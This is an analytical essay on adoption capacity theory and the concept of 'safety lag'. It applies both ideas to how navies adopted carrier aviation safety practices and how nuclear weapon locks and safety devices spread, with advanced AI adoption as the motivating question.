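# Which organizations can absorb advanced AI, and whether safety practices keep up

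## Adoption capacity theory and how to measure a lag in safety

Adoption capacity theory, which comes from the study of international politics, explains why some organizations take up a new way of fighting and others do not, even when all of them can get the technology. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, set it out in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) and extended it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In Horowitz's account, adoption depends on how much the innovation costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Armed forces and companies now face both demands with advanced AI. The theory leaves open whether the tests, rules and devices that make a technology safe enter these organizations at the same time as the technology or some years later.

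### Inventing, buying and fielding

Inventing a technology, buying it and fielding it are separate achievements, often by different organizations. Fielding means putting a technology into routine use across an organization, not just testing or piloting it. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, observe that an invention often looks like a single event, whereas its diffusion is continuous and rather slow. Zhu, Kraemer and Xu, who studied internet-based business in a data set of 1,857 firms, divide the process inside a firm into initiation, adoption and routinization. A firm can buy a technology and still be far from using it routinely, so sales figures are weak evidence of fielding.

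Military history has many examples. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe gained access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army first worked out how to combine them to project power quickly. Other armies then reorganized and gained similar advantages. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier but lost its lead to the American and Japanese navies, which found a better use for it.

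Money alone does not close the gap. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), an article on the spread of suicide bombing, Horowitz describes how Al Qaeda prepared its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa. The group had funds, weapons and committed members, but it lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down and that they learn by working with those who have it. It therefore sent commanders and operatives to Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had pioneered the method, to study the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut.

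### The two requirements

Horowitz applies the theory to "major military innovations", which he defines as large changes in the conduct of warfare that are relevant to leading militaries and meant to turn capabilities into power more efficiently. He therefore studies practices, such as carrier warfare, in which the hardware is only one part. He measures the time to adoption from a "demonstration point", when a first user makes the innovation's potential reasonably well known. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima.

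**Financial intensity** is the amount of resources an organization must mobilize to adopt a technology. Horowitz uses two indicators, the unit cost of the hardware and commercial demand. If civilians also want the technology, private firms pay for much of its development and spread it through trade, so each military has less to pay for. Railroads spread densely across the world because shippers of goods wanted them, which made it hard for any army to keep an advantage in rail transport for long. Stealth aircraft technology has a high unit cost and no civilian market, and few countries can imitate it. Horowitz cites a cost of about $150 for a suicide bomb.

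**Organizational capital** is harder to define. Horowitz describes it as "a virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning an organization's ability to alter its doctrine, education and training when warfare changes. He uses three indicators to assess it.

The most intuitive indicator is how broadly an organization defines its critical task. An organization has trouble changing when it confuses its purpose with one way of achieving it. Horowitz's example is the US Army in Vietnam, whose commitment to overwhelming firepower led it to search-and-destroy missions and body counts and made counterinsurgency methods harder to adopt. The US Marines define their objectives more broadly, so they should find change easier. Horowitz scores this indicator by reading a military's internal documents.

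The next indicator is spending on experimentation, which he measures from budgets. A military that already pays people to try out disruptive methods has people who can take on a new one.

The last is age. Older organizations have less organizational capital because they accumulate levels of decision-making, and with them people who can veto a change. Many of those people owe their status to skills that the change would make less valuable. Horowitz counts age from the last change of regime or the last major war that the state lost, rather than from the army's founding, because a defeat can force a military to rebuild.

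In adoption capacity theory, an adopter succeeds when its money and its organizational capital both exceed what the innovation requires. Horowitz does not claim that these two factors fully explain adoption, since threats, geography, domestic politics and information about the innovation also affect what a state tries to do. The theory concerns supply, meaning what an organization can do once it is interested.

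The indicators are coarse. A *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies illustrates this by comparing a Swedish Gotland-class submarine, which costs roughly $100 million and has a crew of 25, with an F-18 fighter jet, which costs roughly $85 million and needs some 20 people to fly and support it. The reviewer rates both as medium on cost and organizational demands. Yet most states operate fighter jets and far fewer operate submarines, which the identical ratings cannot explain. The indicators also leave out how well educated a military's workforce is, as the review points out, and that is a serious omission for a technology that depends on skilled staff.

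### Four combinations of cost and organizational change

Each requirement can be high or low, which gives four combinations. High cost generally favours states that are already rich and powerful, while a need for deep organizational change generally favours smaller, more nimble ones, because success has made the leading organizations inflexible. Either requirement, when high, slows the spread. Organizational demands also prolong the first user's advantage, because rivals cannot meet them with money alone.

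States that do not adopt a military innovation still have to respond to it. Horowitz's dissertation, also titled *The diffusion of military power*, lists the alternatives as countering the innovation, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality. Alliances include "bandwagoning", which means siding with the strong user of the innovation instead of joining others against that state.

Innovations that require both high cost and high organizational change should spread most slowly and give the first successful user the longest lead. They favor rich states that can also reorganize, a small group because wealth and rigidity often go together. Horowitz puts carrier warfare in this category. Most naval powers left the competition, sided with the United States or looked for a counter. Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes the book's finding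 that submarines and anti-ship missiles became a far more popular response than acquiring carriers.

When an innovation has a high financial cost but requires little organizational change, money is the main barrier. The innovation should spread slowly at first, widening the gap between major powers and everyone else, and then faster if the price falls. Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in this category because even a rudimentary bomb gives a state enormous power, without the years of fleet training that a carrier needs. Many states that could have built a bomb preferred to ally with the United States and accept the obligations that came with its protection. The cost has dropped as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience, and a state can also pay for a programme gradually. North Korea built the bomb despite having one of the world's poorest economies, and the Yale Review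 of International Studies uses the case to argue that a state that wants an innovation badly enough will get it. Falling costs answer part of that objection, but explaining why North Korea went ahead when many richer countries held back requires looking at demand.

When an innovation costs little but requires major organizational change, wealth is little help and the established leaders are at a disadvantage. The innovation should spread quickly among young organizations and those in contact with an experienced user, and slowly elsewhere. Suicide terrorism is an example. A group that adopts it must recruit and train differently, and must accept the death of members whose skills it may need. Older groups such as the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) and the Basque group ETA never adopted it. The usual alternatives to adoption, neutrality and alliance, were hardly open to them, because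 a terrorist group cannot declare itself neutral and is usually too small for an ally to protect. The PIRA kept improving its existing methods. A state in the same position would have more options, such as an alliance with a proficient user.

An innovation that costs little and requires little organizational change should spread fastest of all and give its first user the shortest advantage. It erodes the position of the leading powers because nearly every state can adopt it, and few need an alternative. States that abstain probably do so because they do not want it. None of the book's four cases fits this category, so the book leaves untested the one prediction that would apply to cheap software.

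The remaining case is the battle fleet of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, built around the all-big-gun battleship. Horowitz scores it as medium on both requirements. His account adds to the simple rule that cost favours the strong. Britain's *Dreadnought* outclassed all earlier battleships, including Britain's own. Germany, which had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon, could therefore gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority.

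### The dispute over age and size

Suicide bombing is the book's only case with enough potential adopters for a large statistical test, and the theory's critics have focused on it. Horowitz began with a database of 823 terrorist groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He estimated how the chance of adoption varied with a group's age. He used age to measure organizational capital because there were no reliable data on critical tasks and experimentation.

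Younger groups adopted more often. In the simplest model, each extra year of age is associated with about 6 percent lower odds of adoption, and the relationship holds when Horowitz controls for groups' motives, region and links to Al Qaeda. But when he let the effect of age differ between religious and non-religious groups, it was concentrated in the religious ones. A religiously motivated group had a 50 to 60 percent probability of adopting in its first five years, falling to 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For non-religious groups, the probability never rose above 7.5 percent, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz's explanation is that religious networks passed on the tacit knowledge needed to adopt, and that flexibility was not enough for a young group without teachers.

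In *The Spread of Military Innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged the result. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Their first objection is that size is a better measure of a group's rigidity than age. Horowitz had drawn on Clayton Christensen's research on disruptive innovation in business, but Christensen wrote about the difficulties of large firms, and his examples included young firms that failed to adapt and old ones that succeeded. When Gilli and Gilli added size to the analysis, it had either no effect on adoption or a positive one. If large groups are more rigid, the theory implies a negative effect.

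Horowitz replied that he had never meant to apply Christensen directly. He had drawn on a wider literature, particularly Rebecca Henderson's study of firms that make equipment for printing computer chips, and he saw no theoretical reason to connect group size with suicide bombing. He also found the size data too crude, since a single category covered groups of 100 members and groups of 1,000. Gilli and Gilli rightly concede the point about the data. Horowitz's theoretical argument is weaker, because Henderson herself wrote about "large established firms", and he suggested in a footnote to his 2010 article that size may well work against disruptive innovations, though the data to test this were lacking.

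The objection to how Horowitz measured age is more damaging. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and dissolved within a year gets an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted just as long gets an age of 1, though neither had time to become bureaucratic. The variable therefore reflects the era in which a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after September 11, 2001. Those groups may have been more flexible than earlier ones, but they may also have formed when suicide bombing was the obvious tactic to copy, or formed in order to use it.

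Horowitz replied that the theory called for comparing groups founded before and after the method's debut in the early 1980s. He ran further tests that accounted for when groups stopped being active and excluded those that had ended before 1987. As Gilli and Gilli point out, this still does not separate flexibility from exposure.

Gilli and Gilli add that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in suicide bombing. On that assumption, all 192 non-adopters count as unable to adopt, though some may not have wanted to. As a rough measure of the incentive, they used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting, reasoning that a better-protected enemy makes suicide attacks more attractive. When they included this measure, the theory's main variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. The measure is itself flawed because it covers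 mobile forces, while suicide bombers mostly strike fixed targets such as police stations, and because the data stop in 2001.

The statistical test is weak evidence for the theory, because being young, being exposed to the tactic and wanting to use it are too closely linked in the data to separate their effects. The wider claim that organizational obstacles slow the spread of innovations is better supported. Gilli and Gilli accept it, and report that such obstacles have held back drone warfare.

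### The danger of circular reasoning

The same dispute raises a more general problem. If we infer an organization's capacity from whether it adopted an innovation successfully, the explanation can never be wrong, so it predicts nothing. To avoid this, Horowitz asks in the 2010 article for capacity to be measured separately from the outcome, in the period just before the innovation appears.

The Yale Review of International Studies argues that he does not fully escape it, because he never defines organizational capital firmly beyond its indicators. His method of scoring the requirements is also weak, because he estimates the organizational capital an innovation demands from the characteristics of its first user. For example, Hezbollah was a new group with a broadly defined mission when it turned to suicide attacks in 1982, so he infers that the tactic suits new groups with broad missions.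 With only one first user per innovation, it is hard to tell which of that user's traits mattered.

The practical remedy is to record the evidence of capacity before looking at the outcome. For an armed force or a company about to buy an AI system, this evidence might include how much it spent on experiments in recent years, how many of its staff it had trained, and whether earlier technologies had changed whom it hired and promoted. If the evidence suggests low capacity and the organization fields the system anyway, researchers should be able to see that the theory's prediction was wrong.

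### Defining safety lag

Adoption capacity theory deals with whether an organization can use a capability effectively. Horowitz has given a reason to think that safe use comes later. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that responsible use of an emerging technology is hardest early on, when expertise is low, and that people tend to find safer ways to use it over time. The improvement may not be steady. He described research with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI distrusted algorithms, people who knew a little trusted them too much, and people who knew more judged them better. An organization could therefore be more accident-prone in its second year with a system than in its first.

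Safety lag is the time between an organization's first operational use of a capability and its routine use of a practice that controls one of the main known hazards. A safety practice can be a device, a test, a rule or a routine. The lag runs from operational use rather than trials, and ends only when the organization routinely follows the practice, even if it published a safety manual earlier. The lag is zero if the practice becomes routine on the first day of use, and negative if it was routine earlier, as when an organization already tests everything it buys. If an organization has not adopted the practice, its lag is at least the time since first use. Leaving out such organizations would make the average lag look shorter than it is.

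Choosing which safety practice to study requires as much care as measuring capacity. Someone who starts from a famous accident and then looks for the measure that would have prevented it will nearly always find a lag. It also helps to record when the hazard became known, because a five-year lag during which nobody understood the danger calls for a different remedy from one during which everyone understood it and nobody acted.

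People who say that safety "lags behind" may mean that each adopter starts using a safety practice later than the capability, or that the practice takes longer than the capability to spread from the first adopter to later ones. The first can be true without the second. Suppose one organization starts using a capability in 2000 and adds the safety practice in 2005, and another starts in 2003 and adds the practice in 2008. Both have a lag of five years, but the capability and the practice each took three years to spread from one to the other. If the second organization had waited until 2010 to add the practice, its lag would have been seven years, and the practice would have taken five years to spread. In general, the practice spreads more slowly than the capability exactly when later adopters have longer lags than the first. If later adopters learn from the first one's mistakes, their lags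 are shorter and the practice spreads faster than the capability.

### What happens when everyone adopts at once

The speed at which a capability spreads matters even if no organization's lag changes. Suppose ten organizations adopt a capability, one each year, and each needs five years to add the safety practice. The first finishes adding it just as the sixth adopts the capability, so at most five are exposed at any one time. The last finishes fourteen years after the first adopted the capability. In total, the ten use the capability without the practice for 50 organization-years.

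If the same ten organizations instead adopt at a rate of one a month, the total is still 50 organization-years, but all ten are exposed together from the tenth adoption until the first organization completes its five years. If an exposed organization has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year, the expected number of accidents is one in either case. But a flaw common to all the systems could affect all ten exposed organizations at once if adoption is fast, and no more than five if it is slow.

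Slow adoption also gives later adopters time to learn from the first. Suppose the practice becomes available ready-made once the first adopter has finished developing it, and any organization that adopts the capability from then on installs the practice from the start. With one adoption a year, the last five organizations are never exposed, which halves the total exposure. With one a month, having the practice ready-made makes no difference, because all ten organizations were using the capability more than four years before the practice existed.

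| Pattern of adoption | Most exposed at once | Total exposure (organization-years) | Period in which any are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year, each takes five years to add the practice | 5 | 50 | 14 years |
| One a month, each takes five years to add the practice | 10 | 50 | 5 years 9 months |
| One a year, later adopters start with the practice | 5 | 25 | 9 years |

The arithmetic weights all organizations equally, even though a year of unprotected use by a large air force involves far more flights than a year by a small one. It does indicate that innovations with low cost and low organizational demands, which should spread fastest, are the most likely to leave many users exposed at the same time.

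Organizations have to adopt safety practices too, and each practice has its own financial cost and organizational demands. A lock that the manufacturer builds into a weapon requires little of the user, but a demanding test programme needs trained staff, time, and commanders or managers willing to accept delay. If these two requirements limit the adoption of safety practices as Horowitz says they limit the adoption of weapons, safety should lag most where a capability is cheap and easy to use but using it safely takes deep organizational change. Such a capability will reach many organizations that lack the means to handle it safely. The lag may be shorter for a capability that is very hard to use, since organizations able to field it probably have the training and discipline that safety requires.

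## Aircraft carriers and the safety of flying from them

Carrier aviation is a test of that last suggestion, because few military capabilities cost as much or require as much of the organization that uses them. Several navies have tried to master it. Most of the evidence on safety is American, because the US Navy has published accident figures going back to the early jet years.

### From spotting to striking

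Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was the world's best at battleship warfare, and it first thought of carrier aircraft as spotters for the battleships' guns, according to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The Japanese and American navies instead treated the carrier as a mobile airfield whose aircraft could attack ships and bases far beyond the range of any gun.

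Careers help explain the difference. The Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft from 1918 until shortly before the Second World War, so the Royal Navy had few senior officers with long experience of flying. In the United States, a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation qualifications, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly, even late in their careers. Ernest King, who led the US Navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot at 48, and William Halsey, who commanded carriers in the Pacific, at 52. Officers like these were senior enough to change how the fleet fought and had a personal stake in doing so.

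### What flying from a carrier demands

To launch an aircraft, the deck crew connects a bar on its nose wheel to a shuttle in the deck, and a catapult pulls the shuttle forward until the aircraft reaches flying speed. Small errors in this process can cause accidents. After one launch accident in the 1970s, engineers could not reproduce the failure, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The Navy added guides to the deck to line up the wheel and reminded operators to inspect the bar before every launch.

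To land, the pilot has to catch one of four cables with a hook under the aircraft's tail. Each cable runs to a braking engine below deck, which a sailor sets for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. The cable can tear the hook out if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea if it is too light.

Between launches and landings, the crew has to fuel, arm, repair and park dozens of aircraft in a very small space. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on the three researchers' long periods aboard American carriers. It describes how one of them tried arranging aircraft on the ship's deck model and blocked the deck so badly that the crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard to clear it. The carrier must also work with the escorts that protect it from submarines, missiles and aircraft. Its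 squadrons join the ship for only part of each cycle of training and deployment.

A navy can buy the ship, the catapults and the aircraft, but it has to develop the practice of carrier warfare on its own, which takes longer than building the equipment. Horowitz found that after 1945 carriers spread further than the practice of carrier warfare, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly.

### The Soviet Union and China

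For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders relied on submarines and missiles to threaten American carriers. The Kiev-class ships, which entered service from 1975, carried helicopters and short-range jets that took off vertically. While the first Soviet carrier for conventional fighters, later named *Admiral Kuznetsov*, was still fitting out, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that the Soviet Navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each before it came near Western numbers of aircraft and flights, and that it would lose lives along the way. The navy had no tradition of large carrier operations, its structure was more rigid than the American navy's, and its enlisted sailors received far less on-the-job training.

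*Kuznetsov* entered service in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved, and a Ukrainian shipyard scrapped its unfinished nuclear-powered successor. Russia sent *Kuznetsov* into combat off the Syrian coast in 2016 and lost two fighters in about three weeks, after trouble with the arresting cables. The ship then went into a refit and was still out of service in 2025. This record fits the forecast, but it is not a clean test, because the money ran out just as the training should have begun.

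China is the more informative case because it has had the money. It bought *Kuznetsov*'s unfinished sister ship from Ukraine in 1998 and commissioned it as *Liaoning* in 2012. *Shandong*, a Chinese-built ship of similar design, followed in 2019. Both launch aircraft from a ramp, which limits the fuel and weapons an aircraft can carry. *Fujian*, the first Chinese carrier with catapults, entered service in November 2025, 27 years after China bought the hull that became *Liaoning*. China began 2026 with three carriers, while the United States had eleven. *Liaoning* and *Shandong* operated in the western Pacific at the same time in 2025, but no Chinese carrier has fought. *Fujian*'s crews are still at the start of the learning that Rochlin and colleagues described.

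### Fuel and fire in 1942

Carriers of the Second World War held large stores of aviation gasoline, whose vapour explodes easily. At the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, the American carrier *Lexington* survived torpedo and bomb damage and was landing aircraft again when leaking vapour exploded and doomed the ship. A month later, at Midway, the crew of *Yorktown* drained the fuel lines and filled them with carbon dioxide before Japanese dive bombers arrived. After the bombs hit, the crew put out the fires and had the ship under way again within about two hours. The next wave of Japanese pilots mistook it for a different, undamaged carrier. *Yorktown* eventually sank, but only after several torpedo hits.

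Japan lost all four of its carriers at Midway to fire. American bombs reached hangars full of fuelled and armed aircraft, and the hangars' closed sides trapped vapour and blast. Most American hangars could be opened to the air. Japanese ships also depended on small parties of damage-control specialists, while the US Navy trained more of each crew to control damage. The Americans were also lucky that their bombers arrived at a very bad moment for any carrier.

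Bad timing played less of a part in the loss of the Japanese carrier *Taiho* in June 1944. A single torpedo cracked its fuel tanks, and the crew tried to clear the vapour by running the ventilation, which spread it through the ship until it exploded. So two years after Midway, fuel safety was routine in the American navy but not in the Japanese navy. The American practice came twenty years after the navy's first carrier, in 1922, but *Yorktown*'s crew adopted it a month after the loss of *Lexington*.

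### Accidents in the jet age

After the US Navy introduced its first operational jet in 1947, flying became far more dangerous than the fleet's wartime success would suggest. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) puts the Navy and Marine Corps accident rate for 1954 at almost 55 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The two services lost 776 aircraft and 535 aviators that year. Dunn, a retired admiral who had commanded the Naval Safety Center, attributes the later fall in the accident rate to a series of reforms. Later rates appear in *Toward Zero Mishaps* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) and *Navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps* (Navy Times, 2015).

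| Year | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Services covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | almost 55 | Navy and Marine Corps | Dunn |
| 1956 | 33.5 | Navy and Marine Corps | Dunn |
| 2006 | 1.55 | Navy | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2013 | 0.48 | Navy, crewed aircraft | Navy Times |

The definition of a serious accident has changed, so small differences between years mean little, but no change of definition could produce a fall from 55 to about 1. The modern "Class A" category covers deaths, permanent total disabilities and damage above a set sum.

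Jets caused trouble partly because they were fast and burned fuel quickly. In 1950, off Korea, two carriers tried to exchange 64 jets in bad weather, with no airfield ashore to send them to. The planners had not allowed for how quickly jets burn fuel, and the crews wrecked many of the aircraft getting them down. Rubel (2010) describes this incident in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* and blames the Navy's culture as much as its machines. Naval aviators prized individual skill. That worked with propeller aircraft, which all handled in much the same way, but improvising in a jet was dangerous. By Rubel's account, the culture changed more than a decade after the technology did.

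In a talk published as Pritzker Military Museum and Library's *Vice Admiral Robert Dunn transcript*, Dunn recalls, for example, that when he joined his first squadron, the operations officer told him to take an aircraft and meet him over a bridge near San Francisco. Dunn, who had not been briefed, circled there until the officer dived at him out of the sun to see whether he could handle an attack.

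The Navy introduced its remedies one at a time. In 1951 it moved its small aviation safety office from the Pentagon to Norfolk, Virginia, but gave it few staff and little influence. According to Rubel, the Navy's early safety agency had 25 people and the Air Force's had 525. James Flatley, a fighter ace, became head of the office in 1953. That year a Marine transport crashed in Florida, killing 40 of the 42 officer cadets aboard. Flatley sent the head of the Navy a 64-page critique of aviation safety, which led to changes in organization and procedure. In 1968 the office became a full command, responsible for ships and submarines as well.

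The angled deck was a British invention. On a straight deck, an aircraft that missed every cable ran on towards the aircraft parked at the bow. With the landing strip turned a few degrees to one side, the pilot could open the throttle, take off and try again. According to a U.S. Navy chronology, a general programme to convert carriers to angled decks was approved in May 1954. The optical landing system, also British, replaced an officer's hand signals with a light that showed the pilot whether the approach was too high or too low.

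Changing how people flew took longer. Until 1958, a new pilot usually learned to fly a squadron's aircraft from the squadron. That year the Navy set up two replacement air groups, one on each coast, to train pilots and mechanics on each type of aircraft before they joined the fleet. Pilots had gone through similar training groups on their way to a carrier during the Second World War, but the Navy dropped the practice soon after the war.

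When pilots from different squadrons trained together, they found they had learned different methods. Dunn repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, that pilots of one light attack jet landed with their air brakes open in one fleet and closed in the other. In May 1961 the Navy adopted a programme of standard procedures known as NATOPS. Serving pilots wrote the manuals, rather than headquarters staff, and every user could propose changes. Within the year the Navy had issued manuals for 47 types of aircraft. Some aviators complained that standard methods would leave pilots unable to think for themselves in an emergency. Rubel adds that they also objected because the new discipline made worthless some of the skills by which they had recognized a good pilot.

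### The deck fires of 1966 to 1969

None of these reforms dealt with bombs and fuel on a crowded deck. A fire that began with a magnesium flare killed 44 men aboard *Oriskany* in October 1966. In July 1967 a rocket fired accidentally across the deck of *Forrestal* and ruptured another aircraft's fuel tank. The trained firefighters were already at work when bombs lying in the burning fuel began to explode, within about a minute and a half, and killed most of them. In all, the fire killed 134 men. In January 1969 exhaust from an engine-starting unit heated a rocket on *Enterprise* until it exploded, and 28 men died.

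The Navy responded by teaching firefighting to whole crews, since a ship could lose its specialists in the first explosion. It installed systems that flood the flight deck with water and foam, and gave bombs a coating that delays their explosion in a fire. The worst later deck accident on an American carrier, a crash aboard *Nimitz* in 1981, killed 14. The main hazard had been clear since Midway, but the full set of remedies took another quarter of a century. The Navy had also forgotten part of the lesson, since *Yorktown*'s generation already knew the value of training many sailors to fight fires.

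### High reliability organizations

By the 1980s, outsiders were studying the flight deck for its safety. Rochlin and colleagues followed two carriers, *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, through training and deployment, and found that their crews did not simply follow orders and a manual. The most junior sailor on the deck could stop flight operations without asking anyone, and nobody punished him if he was wrong. Officers planned the next day's flying mostly by arguing with one another, and appealed to a superior only when they got stuck.

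Much of the safety came from deliberate duplication. As many as a dozen people might listen for departures from the routine while sailors set the arresting engines for an incoming aircraft. *Enterprise* took its 250,000th landing during the study. Each landing required four engine settings, or about a million in total, and the researchers found no recorded case in which a wrong setting had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years.

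Carriers did this with crews that were largely young and new, because almost the whole crew turned over every forty months or so. Long-serving petty officers carried much of the knowledge from ship to ship, and sailors learned the rest through constant teaching. The written procedures recorded past mistakes and helped sailors avoid them, but did not explain how to run the ship as a whole. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

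This work led to the idea of a **high reliability organization**, one that performs complex and hazardous tasks over long periods with far fewer serious failures than one would expect from their difficulty. Such organizations have deep technical expertise, prioritize safety and pay attention to small problems before they grow. The idea was a reply to normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems.

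The evidence for this well-known idea is limited. The researchers chose organizations that already had good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so they could not show which habits produced the safety. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies looked at parts of organizations, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole. *Enterprise* ran onto a rock off San Diego during the years of the studies. The flight decks impressed visitors, but naval aviation as a whole had more accidents per hour than the Air Force.

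Reliability also has to be maintained. APSF (2003), a publication on patient safety, describes how the crew of the American submarine *Greeneville* stopped questioning their captain and within hours hit a Japanese fishing boat. Safety in carrier aviation has also slipped. Everstine (2025), in *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*, reports that the Navy had 11 Class A flight accidents before the year was over. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that Class A aviation accidents of all kinds rose from eight in fiscal 2024 to 14 in fiscal 2025. A retired Navy captain interviewed there blamed part of the rise on the long combat deployment of the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which wore out people and equipment. With numbers this small, a single hard deployment can change the annual figure.

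### How long was the safety lag?

This section counts time for jets from 1947. The date given for each main remedy is only the earliest it could have become routine.

| Practice | Key date | Lag after 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Angled decks | Conversion programme approved in 1954 | More than 7 years |
| Training by aircraft type before joining a squadron | First two groups set up in 1958 | At least 11 years |
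| Standard flight procedures | Ordered in 1961, 47 manuals within the year | About 14 to 15 years |

A reasonable estimate is therefore 7 to 15 years, nearer 7 for hardware and nearer 15 for habits. Counting from the first carriers would give a much longer figure for standard procedures, since Rubel writes that accident rates before the Second World War were hardly lower than in the early jet years. Ignorance was not the main cause of the delay. Flatley had described the problem in 1953, and the Air Force had run a programme of standard procedures and checks for years before the Navy sent its first evaluators to take the Air Force's course. Rubel and Dunn both mention the Navy's reluctance to learn from its rival.

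Despite its training and discipline, the most capable carrier force in the world took more than a decade to fly jets by common rules. Its ability to field a difficult capability did not mean that safety practices followed quickly.

Later adopters can copy safety devices more easily than habits. *Liaoning* had an angled deck and an optical landing aid from its first day in service, so China's lag in adopting them was zero. By that measure, the safety devices spread faster than the capability. China does not publish accident rates, so it is unknown whether its crews have also acquired the habits that Rochlin and colleagues saw.

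### Better aircraft or better practice

Accidents might have fallen simply because the aircraft got better. The early jets had unreliable engines that responded slowly to the throttle, and the Navy ordered several models into production before testing was complete. Rubel thinks the Navy did not overcome the main problems until the F/A-18 Hornet arrived in 1983. Naval aviation matched the Air Force's accident rate only in 1988, as Hornets filled the fleet. Standard procedures had been in force for 27 years by then, so they cannot have been enough by themselves to match that rate. In 1980, *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* in The Christian Science Monitor quoted an admiral who still put the annual loss at "upward of 100" aircraft.

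The Air Force's accident rate also dropped steeply in the late 1940s and 1950s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents*. The Air Force had neither angled decks nor NATOPS, but it was improving both its aircraft and its discipline, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

A comparison from fiscal 1959 comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because it covers Navy pilots flying the same six types of jet. Of those trained by the new replacement groups, 1 in 24 had an accident involving pilot error, compared with 1 in 9 of those trained by their squadrons. The replacement groups had trained 28 percent of these pilots, so about 9.2 percent of all the pilots had such an accident. If training explained the whole difference, moving the rest to replacement groups would have lowered that share to about 4.2 percent, a cut of about 55 percent. The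 Navy's overall rate of major accidents fell by more than half between 1958 and 1963, while it was bringing in some of its most difficult aircraft. Better training could account for much of that decline.

However, nobody assigned pilots to the two kinds of training at random, and Dunn gives no flight hours for either group. Pilots who left the new course partway through the year would have had less time in which to crash. The gap is wide enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

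Training also cannot explain the whole improvement, because the rate fell by about 39 percent between 1954 and 1956, before the replacement groups or NATOPS existed. Angled decks and landing lights cannot explain most of that early fall either, since the Navy had only just begun converting its carriers and, by Dunn's estimate, about 80 percent of naval flying did not take place from carriers. Flatley's reforms, the end of the Korean War and the retirement of the worst early jets may all have contributed, but the published figures do not show how much each did. Better practice is the more plausible explanation for the fall between 1958 and 1963, and better aircraft for the Navy's catching up with the Air Force in the 1980s.

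## How locks and safety devices for nuclear weapons spread

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever a legitimate leader orders its use, and at no other time. Many nuclear safety practices are devices inside the weapon, and a device that makes unwanted use less likely may also delay or prevent wanted use. Armed forces have often resisted such devices for that reason. Otherwise, nuclear weapons should have become safe quickly, if devices are generally easier to adopt than habits. The US Navy, for example, fitted new equipment to its carriers several years before it changed how its pilots flew.

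### What the devices do

A **permissive action link** (PAL) is a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, for example by a thief, an ally or an officer acting without orders. It interrupts the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the correct code. Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that arming takes two different codes, entered at almost the same time, so no single person can do it. Early electromechanical locks used four digits, and later models used six or twelve. Designers buried the lock deep in the weapon to make it hard for a thief to bypass, and they made later weapons disable themselves after tampering or too many wrong codes.

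**Environmental sensing devices** keep a weapon unarmed until it has gone through the physical conditions of its intended flight. For a missile warhead, these are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. A warhead in a bunker or on a truck never goes through this sequence, so the devices make an accidental detonation on the ground less likely. They also make a warhead less useful to a thief who has not stolen the missile.

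Safety devices that rely on sensors can fail when an accident resembles an attack. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out, exposing their sensors to much the same conditions as a deliberate drop. One bomb's parachute opened, and all but one of its safety mechanisms operated as if the crew had dropped it on purpose.

Later American weapons therefore have two switches, as Plummer and Greenwood describe in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*. In a typical design, one switch responds to the weapon's flight, and the other requires a signal that an operator deliberately sends. The signal is a pattern, often of 24 steps, that a fire or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. Most of the switches lock after a single wrong step. Engineers call them "strong links" because they are built to survive a crash.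 They work alongside "weak links", such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, which disable a burning weapon before its protective barrier fails.

If each strong link fails in fewer than one accident in a thousand, and the two fail independently, both should fail in fewer than one accident in a million. If a fire can defeat both links in the same way, their failures are not independent, and the second link adds almost no protection. Designers use two different mechanisms to prevent this, but Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that designers sometimes lack the space to separate the two links fully.

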